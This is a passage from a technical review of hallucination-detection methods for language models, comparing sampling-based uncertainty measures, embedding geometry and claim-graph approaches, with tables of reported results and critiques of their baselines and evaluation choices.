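| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 or 0 | 1.32 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy jumps from 0.67 to 0 at whatever point the entailment model merges the groups, while the three graph measures fall gradually.

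Lin and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from four models (OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5) on three collections of questions. When LLaMA answered TriviaQA, its accuracy was 62%. On the half of the questions with the lowest average distance between answers, it was about 90%. They summarized such results by the accuracy on the retained questions, averaged over all possible cut-offs:

| Ranking of questions (LLaMA, TriviaQA) | Average accuracy on retained questions |
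|---|---|
| Random | 61.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 79.2% |
| Laplacian measure | 85.0% |
| Average distance | 85.3% |
| Perfect | 87.0% |

With LLaMA 2 on the same questions, however, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the Laplacian measure, at 94.0% against 93.1%.

The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of formula. Entailment generally worked better than word overlap or checking that two answers don't contradict each other. For example, one question was why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the sampled answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These don't contradict each other, so a graph based on contradiction indicated low uncertainty even though most of the answers were poor, while one based on entailment indicated high uncertainty.

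### Structural entropy

All of these graphs are symmetric, but implication is not. "Paris, France" implies "France", but not the reverse. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) notes that the standard Laplacian depends on symmetric similarities, and proposes a directed graph instead. Zhao and colleagues also use directed edges, each weighted by the probability that one answer implies the other plus half the probability that the two are neutral. Their method, SeSE, then keeps only the *k* strongest edges from each answer.

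To choose *k*, the method imagines a random walk along the edges. If π(*v*) is the share of time that the walk spends at answer *v* in the long run, the one-dimensional structural entropy is −Σ π(*v*) log₂ π(*v*), and the method looks for the *k* that minimizes it. An algorithm then arranges the answers into groups and subgroups, called an encoding tree, so as to reduce the total

*H* = −Σ (*g* / *vol*) log₂(*V* / *V*ₚ)

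The sum runs over every group and every individual answer in the tree. In the original undirected version, *V* is the sum of the degrees in the group, *V*ₚ is the same sum for the larger group that contains it, *g* is the weight of the edges leaving the group, and *vol* is the sum of all degrees. The SeSE score is the entropy of the best tree the algorithm finds. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as the uncertainty left after optimal compression, and expect it to be higher when the model is hallucinating.

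In the undirected version, each Olympia answer has two links and each Corinth answer has one, so *vol* = 8. Without groups the entropy is 2.25 bits, and putting the two meanings in separate groups lowers it to 1.44. But if all five answers agree and are all linked to one another, the best tree with one level of groups still leaves 1.97 bits, so the unanimous answers score as more uncertain than the divided ones. SeSE uses a directed and pruned graph, so it may not rank the two cases the same way. Still, the example shows that structural entropy measures how well a graph compresses, which differs from how far the answers agree.

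SeSE's published algorithm has a related problem. It rescales the edge weights leaving each answer so that they sum to 1, so ten answers that all imply one another would produce the same graph and score as ten that are all neutral towards one another. Real samples seldom fit either pattern exactly, and the experiments suggest that the method usually works.

Zhao and colleagues tested SeSE on 29 combinations of model and dataset, 25 of them with short answers. The table gives the average AUROC over five datasets. The last three columns come from a test of the method's components, in which they applied the average-distance idea ("degree") to SeSE's own graph and ran SeSE without discarding edges.

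| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Degree on SeSE's graph | SeSE, all edges kept | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.812 | 0.719 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.821 | 0.746 | 0.833 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.827 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.799 |

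SeSE beats semantic entropy by about 7 points on average and kernel language entropy by 2 to 3. Most of that gain comes from the graph, where discarding weak edges adds 3 to 10 points. Replacing the degree measure with structural entropy on the finished graph adds only 0.3 to 2.9. Measuring how well connected the answers are in SeSE's graph would therefore give nearly the same result without an encoding tree.

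In three of the 25 tests, a method that asks a language model to judge the answer or compare it with the samples had a higher AUROC than SeSE. On TriviaQA with Qwen 3 30B, the prompt-based variant of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.86 and SeSE reached 0.79. In the four remaining tests, which scored individual claims in longer answers, SeSE beat the next best method by 2 to 5 points.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

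In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) looked for scatter in embeddings by comparing right and wrong answers that the same model gave to the same question. This removes the authorship confound in the 2025 experiment by Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro.

The researchers wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Australian Open men's singles title, and asked each one about both 2020 and 2022. Ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each answered both versions of every question 150 times, producing 300,000 answers in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an admission of ignorance, and the researchers dropped the admissions, which made up less than 1%. Human annotators checked 1,000 labels and agreed with Claude on 87.9%, so about one label in eight is wrong if the annotators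 were right.

An encoder turned each answer into 384 numbers. For each question and model, the researchers measured the distances between pairs of correct answers and between pairs of hallucinated ones, then compared the two sets of distances using the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length, this is the average gap between matching entries after sorting. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6 have gaps of 1, 2 and 3, so their Wasserstein distance is 2. To estimate how large a Wasserstein distance would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the correct and hallucinated labels 100 times and recalculated it each time. This test is sounder than the p-values in the 2025 study because shuffling preserves the dependence between distances that share an answer.

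The average Wasserstein distance was 1.02 with the real labels and 0.34 with shuffled ones. The real value exceeded the shuffled baseline for 87.6% of questions, ranging from 81.5% for Gemma 2 9B to 94.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The baseline appears to be the average of the shuffled values, which about half of questions would exceed by chance, so 87.6% is not the share of questions with a statistically significant difference. Still, the threefold difference in averages is strong evidence that the two groups differ.

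The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is more spread out. Ricco and colleagues conclude from charts of the distances that correct answers cluster more tightly, but they acknowledge that the distributions overlap substantially. Distances between a correct and a hallucinated answer were only 1.13 times as large as distances within the groups.

### Why only held-out answers count

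To separate the groups more clearly, the researchers used Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which the group averages lie far apart relative to the spread within each group:

**v** ∝ (**S** + λ**I**)⁻¹ (**μ**_G − **μ**_H)

Here **μ**_G and **μ**_H are the average embeddings of the correct ("genuine") and hallucinated answers, **S** measures the spread within the groups, and λ is a constant that limits overfitting. Projecting every answer onto this line raised the ratio of between-group to within-group distances from 1.13 to 7.26.

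That increase is weak evidence of a real difference. In a plane, a straight line can split any three points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one line. In 384 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for up to 385 points, unless they line up in special ways. With only 150 answers per question, some direction would separate the groups even if the labels were random. The constant λ reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Ricco and colleagues published shuffled-label results for the original distances but not for the ratio after projection.

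Answers the researchers did not use to find the direction provide better evidence. For each question and model, they fitted the direction to two-thirds of the labelled answers and classified the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. They projected each held-out answer onto the line and measured its distances to the correct and hallucinated answers from the fitted two-thirds. They then compared each set of distances with the distances within that group, and gave the answer the label of the group that matched more closely.

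The average accuracy was 87.2% and the average F1 score was 90.7%. But most of the answers were hallucinated, so a rule that labels every answer "hallucinated" would also be right most of the time. The second column gives that rule's approximate accuracy, which is the share of hallucinated answers.

| Model | Always "hallucinated" | Fisher method | Gain in points | F1 of Fisher method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
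| Mistral 7B | 87.6% | 86.8% | −0.8 | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 84.8% | 90.9% | 6.1 | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4% | 89.1% | 7.7 | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.9% | 86.1% | 0.2 | 91.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 86.9% | 92.5% | 5.6 | 95.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 73.4% | 82.7% | 9.3 | 86.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.4% | 85.2% | 18.8 | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 7.0 | 88.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.3% | 88.3% | 2.0 | 93.0% |
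| Qwen 2.5 32B | 78.5% | 85.5% | 7.0 | 89.1% |
| Average | 80.9% | 87.2% | 6.3 | 90.7% |

The paper's conclusion claims F1 scores above 90% "across all models", but four of the ten fall short. F1 is also a poor measure of how much the method adds. If "hallucinated" is the positive class, labeling every answer "hallucinated" yields an F1 of about 89%, because it catches every hallucination and is right 80.9% of the time. Phi-4 has the lowest F1 in the table but by far the largest gain over this baseline, because its answers were the most evenly divided between hallucinated and correct. For Mistral 7B, the method does slightly worse than the baseline.

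Ricco and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of projecting the embeddings, not with semantic entropy or any other established detector. The best accuracies of these alternatives were between 71% and 74%, below the 80.9% of the constant rule, so they are weak baselines.

### What the labels teach the method

Performance improved quickly up to about 30 labelled answers and levelled off at 50 to 60, hence the claim that 30 to 50 annotations are enough. That number covers only one question and one model, and another question needs new labels and a new direction. An annotator must already know the correct answer to provide the labels, and could then check the remaining answers directly. Semantic entropy, by contrast, needs no labels.

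Because the method is fitted to labeled answers, it could also succeed without detecting anything general about hallucination. A direction fitted to answers about the 2020 Australian Open may only separate texts that name Novak Djokovic from texts that name other players. Ricco and colleagues repeated the analysis with every word cut to its stem, and accuracy barely changed, at 87.0%. This rules out word endings as the explanation but not names, which stemming still leaves distinct. They leave open whether the directions for different questions have anything in common.

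The definition of a hallucinated answer also complicates the result. The prompt asked for long, detailed answers, and Claude had to mark an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false claim or failed to address the question. An answer that named the right winner but gave the wrong score could therefore be labeled hallucinated. Some of the measured scatter may also come from off-topic answers from base models, as in the 2025 study.

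The researchers kept a question only if the model had given at least five correct and five hallucinated answers, which excluded 22.3% of question-model pairs. The rule is reasonable, since the spread of two or three answers can't be measured, but it removes every question that a model nearly always gets wrong, whether it repeats one error or makes different wrong guesses. The study therefore can't show whether those errors scatter.

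It also weakens the paper's conclusion that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve knowledge the model has. The selection guarantees that each remaining question has some correct answers, and five out of 150 is a low standard for knowledge. One question asks which country won rugby's Six Nations Championship, and a model that picked one of the six teams at random would be right about 25 times in 150.

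### Errors that a model repeats

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If ten samples all express one meaning, their similarity graph is the same whether that meaning is true or false. The Laplacian measure is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0 in both cases, and no other formula applied to the graph could distinguish them. Lin and colleagues, who developed one of the sampling methods, warned that it may miss factual errors inherited from the training data.

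Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, and sampled 15 more with moderate randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing according to an entailment model, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested detectors on four models and two question sets, using equal numbers of self-consistent and other errors. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight model and question-set combinations.

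| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition. The researchers selected errors on which all samples agreed, while correct answers sometimes vary, so the errors should look at least as certain. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, yet they too did worse on repeated errors. The classifier, which reads the vectors that the model computes for each token, lost the least when its training and test questions came from the same collection.

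How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. Tan and colleagues counted them in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell markedly, while self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. The paper gives these counts only in charts. The models date from 2024 and the questions were short ones about trivia and science, so the trend may not hold for larger models or longer answers. The counts also depend on the sampling, because more randomness or more samples would turn some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones.

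If the trend holds, sampling methods will become less useful as models improve. AUROC is an average over hallucinated items, so a detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average of its values for the two kinds of error. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. For a model that makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per thousand questions, its overall AUROC is 0.79. For a better model that makes 10 of each, it drops to 0.68, although the detector is no worse at detecting either kind.

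One response is to accept this limit and use agreement to detect guessing rather than falsehood. Tan and colleagues instead used a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap is low partly because of the larger model's greater knowledge, and the result covers only one pair of models. Still, it suggests that many repeated errors are particular to one model.

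Comparing samples from both models would make use of this, but Tan and colleagues estimate that such methods need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. Their method passes the original answer once through a second model and trains a classifier on that model's hidden states. The final score is (1 − λ) times the first classifier's score plus λ times the second's, where λ is now a weight chosen on validation data. When training and test questions came from the same collection, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

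For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B to science questions, the classifier on that model's own hidden states reached 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the second model, the best value of λ, the weight on the second model, was 1, so the final score of 0.869 did not use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In that case the detector relies on what a larger model has learned about the subject and no longer measures the writer model's uncertainty.

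## What does a graph of an answer's claims reveal?

Comparing whole samples works best for short answers. A ten-sentence biography may contain one wrong detail among dozens of right ones, and several sampled biographies of the same person will differ in wording and choice of detail even when they are all accurate. Several groups therefore break an answer into single facts or reasoning steps, check each one, and use a graph to record the connections between them.

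### One false fact among four

Suppose a source says that Ada Holm, an invented scientist, was born in Bergen, trained as a chemist and founded the Holm Institute, which is in Trondheim. A model summarizes it in two sentences: "Ada Holm was born in Bergen and trained as a chemist. She founded the Holm Institute in Oslo." A language model could extract four triples from this summary:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Does the source support it? |
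|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Holm | born in | Bergen | yes |
| Ada Holm | trained as | chemist | yes |
| Ada Holm | founded | Holm Institute | yes |
| Holm Institute | located in | Oslo | no |

A sentence-level check gives the second sentence a single score. A high score doesn't show whether the founder, the institute or the city is wrong, and the entailment model may accept the sentence because most of it matches the source. Checking each triple flags the city. To build the graph, the extractor must also identify "She" as Ada Holm, which a checker can't do if it sees only the second sentence. The graph's links then show which other claims depend on the error. If a third sentence said that the mayor of Oslo opened the institute, the graph would connect that claim to the doubtful one.

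The graph has five nodes and four edges. Replacing Oslo with Trondheim makes the summary correct but does not change the graph's shape. A graph can therefore help to locate an error even if false answers have graphs of the same shape as true ones, so a method's success at locating errors is not evidence of a structural difference.

### Checking triples against a source

GraphEval, by Sansford and colleagues, follows the procedure in the example and uses Claude 2 to extract the triples in one call. It labels the whole answer hallucinated if the entailment model gives any triple a probability above 50% of being inconsistent with the source.

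The researchers tested it on human-annotated summaries of news articles: 1,600 in SummEval, 235 in QAGS-C and 239 in QAGS-X. The baseline applied the same entailment model to the whole summary. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated items and its accuracy on correct ones. Guessing gives 50%.

| Entailment model | SummEval, whole → triples | QAGS-C, whole → triples | QAGS-X, whole → triples |
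|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain, weighted by dataset size, is 6.2 points. There is almost no gain on QAGS-X, where summaries average 18 words, compared with 63 in SummEval and 49 in QAGS-C. This is consistent with the gain coming from splitting the text, since an 18-word summary has little to split. The links between triples can't be responsible because the entailment model receives each triple alone. A useful control would have been to split the summaries into short, plain sentences with the pronouns replaced by names.

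The decision rule may also contribute. Flagging an answer when any triple fails is stricter than applying the same threshold once to the whole answer. If the entailment model wrongly rejected 5% of supported triples independently, it would flag 40% of correct answers with ten triples. But the model may have been too lenient on whole summaries, in which case a lower threshold would have recovered part of the gain without triples. AUROC would separate the two explanations better than balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold.

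Sansford and colleagues also asked a language model to correct the summaries by repairing only the facts in the flagged triples. According to the detector, this removed 54% to 70% of the hallucinations and worked better than simply asking the model to correct the summary in seven of nine comparisons. The researchers call these "believed" corrections because the same detector found the errors and graded the repairs.

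### Comparing triples across samples

A detector with no source to check against can compare an answer's facts with other samples from the same model. *FactSelfCheck* extracts triples from the answer with Llama 3.1 70B and scores each by the share of samples that don't support it. If the answer places the Holm Institute in Oslo and 5 of 20 samples agree, that triple scores 0.75. A sentence usually takes the highest score among its triples.

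The method has three versions. One extracts a graph from every sample and looks for an exact match, another asks a language model whether each sample's graph supports the fact, and the last asks the same question about the sample's text. The last two differ mainly in whether the sample is a graph or plain text, so comparing them tests what the graphs add. The developers used the GPT-3 biographies from *SelfCheckGPT* (WikiBio) and their own FavaMultiSamples, which has 460 answers to varied requests. The scores are AUC-PR:

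| Method | WikiBio, sentences | FavaMultiSamples, sentences | WikiBio, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 0.936 | 0.469 | 0.862 |
| Facts against sample texts | 0.925 | 0.428 | 0.934 |
| Facts against sample graphs, model as judge | 0.918 | 0.406 | 0.923 |
| Facts against sample graphs, exact match | 0.885 | 0.485 | 0.880 |

Turning the samples into graphs gives no consistent benefit. When a language model is the judge, plain text does better than graphs in all three columns. Exact matching does best on FavaMultiSamples but worst of the three versions on WikiBio. The developers attribute this difference to features of the text, such as the number of lists.

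Splitting the answer into facts doesn't reliably improve the detection of false sentences either, but it does help find the false facts inside them. SelfCheckGPT doesn't score single facts, so in the single-fact test each fact received the average score of the sentences containing it. At thresholds chosen on the same data, both methods caught about 95% of the hallucinated facts, but FactSelfCheck wrongly flagged 47% of the correct ones and SelfCheckGPT flagged 68%. GPT-4o labeled the facts by comparing each one with the person's Wikipedia biography.

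More precise feedback also improved correction. GPT-4o rewrote the biographies from its own knowledge, and 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of false sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of false facts raised it to 31%. Most sentences were still wrong, since locating an error doesn't provide the correct fact.

The extra detail requires more calls to a language model. An average WikiBio passage has 8 sentences and 23 facts. With 20 samples, SelfCheckGPT requires about 160 calls and the text version of FactSelfCheck about 470. Exact matching requires only about 30.

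### Passing doubt along the links

GraphEval and FactSelfCheck score each fact separately. *Enhancing Uncertainty Modeling with Semantic Graph for Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the graph's links to calculate scores. Its method starts with the uncertainty in a language model's output probabilities, which most earlier methods measure one token at a time. It then links entities and sentences in a graph, passes uncertainty between related entities, and adjusts each sentence's score by the probability that its neighbours contradict it. The paper reports a 19.78% improvement in detecting hallucinated passages in experiments on two datasets. The contradiction step would not help with the Holm summary, because its sentences agree with each other.

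Links between claims are easiest to justify in reasoning, where one step depends on another. Suppose a customer buys two 40-euro items at a 25% discount. A model wrongly calculates the reduced price as 35 euros each, then gives a total of 70. The second step is correct given the first, so checking it alone would not reveal the error.

*Hallucination Detection from Structural Reasoning Model*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to carry such errors forward:

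1. A language model states which conditions and earlier claims each step relies on, which gives a directed graph without loops.
2. A checker compares each step only with its "parents", the claims it relies on.
3. A "mass-flow" rule combines the checks into one score for the answer, which the researchers interpret as information lost along the graph.

A simplified rule of this kind would multiply the scores along a path. If the reduced price has a support score of 0.1 and the multiplication step has a score of 0.95, the total has a score of 0.095, even though the multiplication itself is almost certainly valid.

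The researchers tested the method on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). It beat existing methods by the widest margin on long mathematical and programming answers, and was competitive with them on the shorter factual ones. Long answers have more dependencies, but they also have more steps to check separately, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the links between claims explain the larger advantage.

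### An ablation of the graph network

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, tested their method with the graph component removed. They extract triples from an answer and ten further samples and build a graph for each text. A graph network then mixes each entity's embedding with those of its neighbours. A triple from the answer gains a point if a sample contains a triple with the same subject, a similar relation and an object with a similar embedding. It loses a point if the object is similar but the subject or relation doesn't match.

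The method adds three "reverse" checks, which ask a language model to recover a triple's subject, relation or object from the rest. A weighted sum of the four scores decides whether each triple is hallucinated. The researchers tested the method on PHD, a set of 300 ChatGPT articles about single entities, on WikiBio, and on a 60-passage subset of WikiBio. The table gives accuracy on whole passages:

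| Version | PHD | WikiBio | WikiBio subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.3% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Without the graph network | 66.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| Without any comparison between samples | 67.7% | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| Without the reverse checks | 40.3% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| Best of six other detectors | 65.7% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Flagging every passage | – | 95.0% | 80.0% |

The ten-point drop on WikiBio is weak evidence for the graph network, because only 12 of the 238 passages are free of errors and flagging every passage would be more accurate than any version of the method. On the other two datasets, removing the network changes the result by about five passages in 300 and two in 60. The reverse checks, which use no graph, matter far more on PHD.

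Oddly, in the WikiBio column, removing the graph network hurts more than removing the whole comparison between samples, so the comparison without the network is worse than no comparison. The settings may have suited only the full method. The *FactSelfCheck* paper objects that Fang and colleagues tuned six settings on the evaluation data, and omits a comparison with their results for that reason.

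Fang and colleagues also showed that the network raises the average similarity between neighbouring entities on WikiBio from 0.25 to 0.56. Mixing neighbours' embeddings would tend to do this for both true and false answers, so the increase confirms that the network combines context but doesn't show that the context reveals hallucination.

### Comparing whole graphs

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares an answer's graph as a whole with a graph of known facts. These facts come from a supplied document or from Wikidata, a public database, supplemented by short descriptions from Wikidata and Wikipedia. For each triple in the answer, the method selects the most similar known triple. It then gives labels with similar embeddings the same name and compares the two graphs with a Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel.

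The kernel starts with each node's label. In each of five rounds, it replaces every label with a combination of the node's own label and those of its neighbours, then counts the labels that the two graphs share. For the Holm summary and its source, the nodes are Ada Holm, Bergen, chemist, the institute and a city:

| Round | Shared labels out of 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | only the cities differ |
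| 1 | 3 | the institute's label now includes its city |
| 2 | 2 | the difference has reached Ada Holm |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | the difference has reached every node |

The total is 9 out of a possible 30, a similarity of 0.30. If the birthplace were false instead, the similarity would be 8/30, or 0.27, so the score depends on where the errors are as well as how many there are.

The kernel doesn't distinguish a false fact from a mismatch in wording. If the source had "chemistry" where the answer has "chemist" and the grouping step failed to match them, a correct summary would score 0.27, lower than the summary with the false city. If the grouping step put Oslo and Trondheim under one name, the summary with the false city would score 1 and the method would miss the error.

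A method that flags answers below a similarity threshold may need a different threshold for each benchmark. Haskins and Adams used the value that scored best on each one, which was 0.15 for SummEval, 0.5 for QAGS-C and 0.3 for WikiBio. An answer with a similarity of 0.30 would therefore count as hallucinated on QAGS-C but correct on SummEval.

With these thresholds, balanced accuracy was 76.1% on SummEval, within the range of GraphEval's three results, and 71.1% on QAGS-C, slightly below all three. However, the two groups appear to have labelled the summaries differently. Haskins and Adams's figures imply that about 10% of their SummEval items and 26% of their QAGS-C items were hallucinated, which does not fit the label ratios of 33% and 48% in the GraphEval paper.

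On WikiBio, where the method relied on Wikidata, its F1 score was 0.841, below both SelfCheckGPT's 0.879 and the 0.844 that flagging every sentence would give. The method flagged 98.4% of the incorrect sentences, but its balanced accuracy of 52.3% implies that it also flagged about 94% of the correct ones. Haskins and Adams attribute the false positives to niche entities that their queries couldn't retrieve from Wikidata. The method has trouble telling false claims from true ones that are missing from the database.

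Haskins and Adams's method also produces explanations by finding pairs of triples that match in two parts and differ in the third. They evaluated 20 of these explanations on a five-point scale. The average score fell from 4.85 for the most serious hallucinations to 3.15 for the mildest, where the method is less likely to find a conflicting pair.

### Tests of the connections themselves

If a detector uses the shape of a graph, corrupting the graph's edges should make it perform worse. *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (2026) reports this test on graphs that align an answer with a reference text. Corrupting the edges reduced performance, so the detector was using more than the meaning of the nodes. However, more corruption did not always produce a worse result. The researchers suggest that some of the rebuilt graphs compensate for the removed or reassigned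 edges.

Another approach is to compare models given the same facts with and without their graph structure. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) studied systems that answer a question by selecting entities from part of a knowledge graph. Their detector marks the entities in the question and the proposed answers, adds a node for the question, and classifies each answer with a trained graph network. For comparison, they trained the text model RoBERTa on the same labels, with the graph written out as a list of triples.

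| Method (F1) | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG (Polish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa, triples as text | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

The graph network did much better than RoBERTa on WebQSP, but RoBERTa is a weak baseline there because it did worse than a rule that ignores its input. RoBERTa accepts only 512 tokens, so its input may not have included the whole list of triples. On ComplexWebQuestions, the largest of the three datasets, RoBERTa did slightly better than the graph network. F1 understates the graph network's value on the two datasets where most answers are wrong, since its AUC-PR on them is 0.94 and 0.90, against a chance level of 0.72.

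*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar graph network to this kind of system. In both cases the graph comes from the knowledge source, and the network judges whether an entity answers the question. Canberra is the correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and the wrong answer to "What is the largest city in Australia?", but its connections to other entities are the same. The alignment experiment also measures how an answer fits its reference. These results are evidence that connections to a source are informative, but they don't show that a false answer's own graph has a distinctive shape.

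### What extraction loses

Every method that extracts triples depends on their accuracy. The detector misses any false claim that the extractor omits, and it may reject a correct answer if the extractor invents a claim. FactSelfCheck found no facts in 1.15% of WikiBio sentences and 6.08% of FavaMultiSamples sentences, and gave these sentences a neutral score of 0.5. It also extracted 85 facts from one WikiBio sentence, although sentences in that dataset average 23 tokens. Its developers had no human annotations for measuring extraction accuracy.

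Even accurate triples can leave out the false part of a sentence. Fang and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity", which yields two true triples, (Einstein, proposal, theory of relativity) and (Einstein, receive, Nobel Prize). The error is in the word "for", since he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. A correct sentence saying that Einstein proposed relativity and won a Nobel Prize would produce the same two triples, so no analysis of the graph could distinguish the two sentences. Sansford and colleagues accept that triples may lose information, and in their extraction prompt they warn against splitting related facts because this could change the meaning.

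Fang and colleagues estimate that about 10.5% of PHD and WikiBio samples contain errors of this kind, and they collected some into a test set called TripleCom. Their method reached 86.3% accuracy and an F1 of 92.7%, well above the next best detector's 68.2% and 81.1%. But both pairs of scores match what a test set containing only hallucinated passages would produce. On such a set, accuracy is the share of passages flagged, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can distinguish a false connection between two true facts from a true one.

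## Can text embeddings separate true answers from plausible false ones?

Comparing embeddings may not catch plausible errors, though the calculation is short enough for a system to run on every answer it produces. A model that names Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia has still named an Australian city. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, predicts that the two answers have almost the same position relative to the question, so the angles between embeddings can't show which one is true.

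### What encoders learn

The prediction rests on how developers train encoders. In contrastive training, each example is a pair of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase or a question and its answer. For a text *a* with partner *b*, a common training loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(*s*(*a*, *b*)/τ) / Σₓ exp(*s*(*a*, *x*)/τ) ]

where *s* is cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the partner and a batch of other texts. Training lowers the loss by moving *a* towards its partner and away from the others.

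Suppose τ is 0.1, the question has a similarity of 0.8 to "Canberra", and the only other texts in the batch have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.01, so training has almost nothing left to reduce. Even if "Sydney" has a similarity of 0.75, it doesn't affect the loss because it isn't in the batch. Adding it as a wrong answer would raise the loss to 0.48, and training would push the embeddings of the two cities apart. Most batches contain unrelated texts rather than plausible wrong answers, so an encoder can achieve a low loss by learning topic and vocabulary.

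Marín calls the prediction a working hypothesis and says no one has yet proved it for encoders in general. One reason to doubt the prediction is that encoders often learn from real questions and their real answers, and more of those pairs will link Australia's capital to Canberra than to Sydney. The true answer to a well-known question could therefore lie slightly closer to the question than a false one.

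The hypothesis also allows "Sydney" and "Canberra" to have different embeddings. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues separated right from wrong answers to a single question fairly well once they had labelled examples. The hypothesis implies that without such labels, the geometry doesn't show which answer is true.

### Sentences with small changes of meaning

An encoder that relies on topic and wording should have trouble with small edits that reverse a sentence's meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity and attributes this to training that derives meaning from surrounding words.

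Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured the problem in 29 encoders. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and turns it back into text. They kept an edited sentence only if an entailment model was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Two annotators checked 200 pairs and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

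The test then compared each edited sentence with a true paraphrase of the original. For "The snake bites the tiger", the paraphrase was "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the edited sentence was "The tiger bites the snake". The table shows how often the encoders placed the edited sentence at least as close to the original as they placed the paraphrase.

| Edit | Edited sentence at least as close |
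|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Add a negation | 29% |
| Swap two participants | 21% |
| Remove a detail | 10% |
| Replace a word with a more general one | 9% |

The encoders got most cases right, so they don't respond to wording alone, but their success depended on the kind of paraphrase. Li and colleagues combined two measures of success into one score between 0 and 1. The encoder bge-base scored 0.95 on paraphrases that shared most of their words with the original and 0.69 on those worded more freely. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.95 and 0.80. The weakest fell below 0.40 on the freer paraphrases, so any limit on embeddings varies considerably between encoders.

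None of the five edits introduces a wrong name or number, the kind of error in the Sydney example. The test also doesn't measure whether an encoder can identify the true sentence. Even if an encoder places a claim far from its negation, the distance is the same whichever of them is false. Such an encoder would be more useful when a source is available, because the detector then only has to find conflicts between the text and the source.

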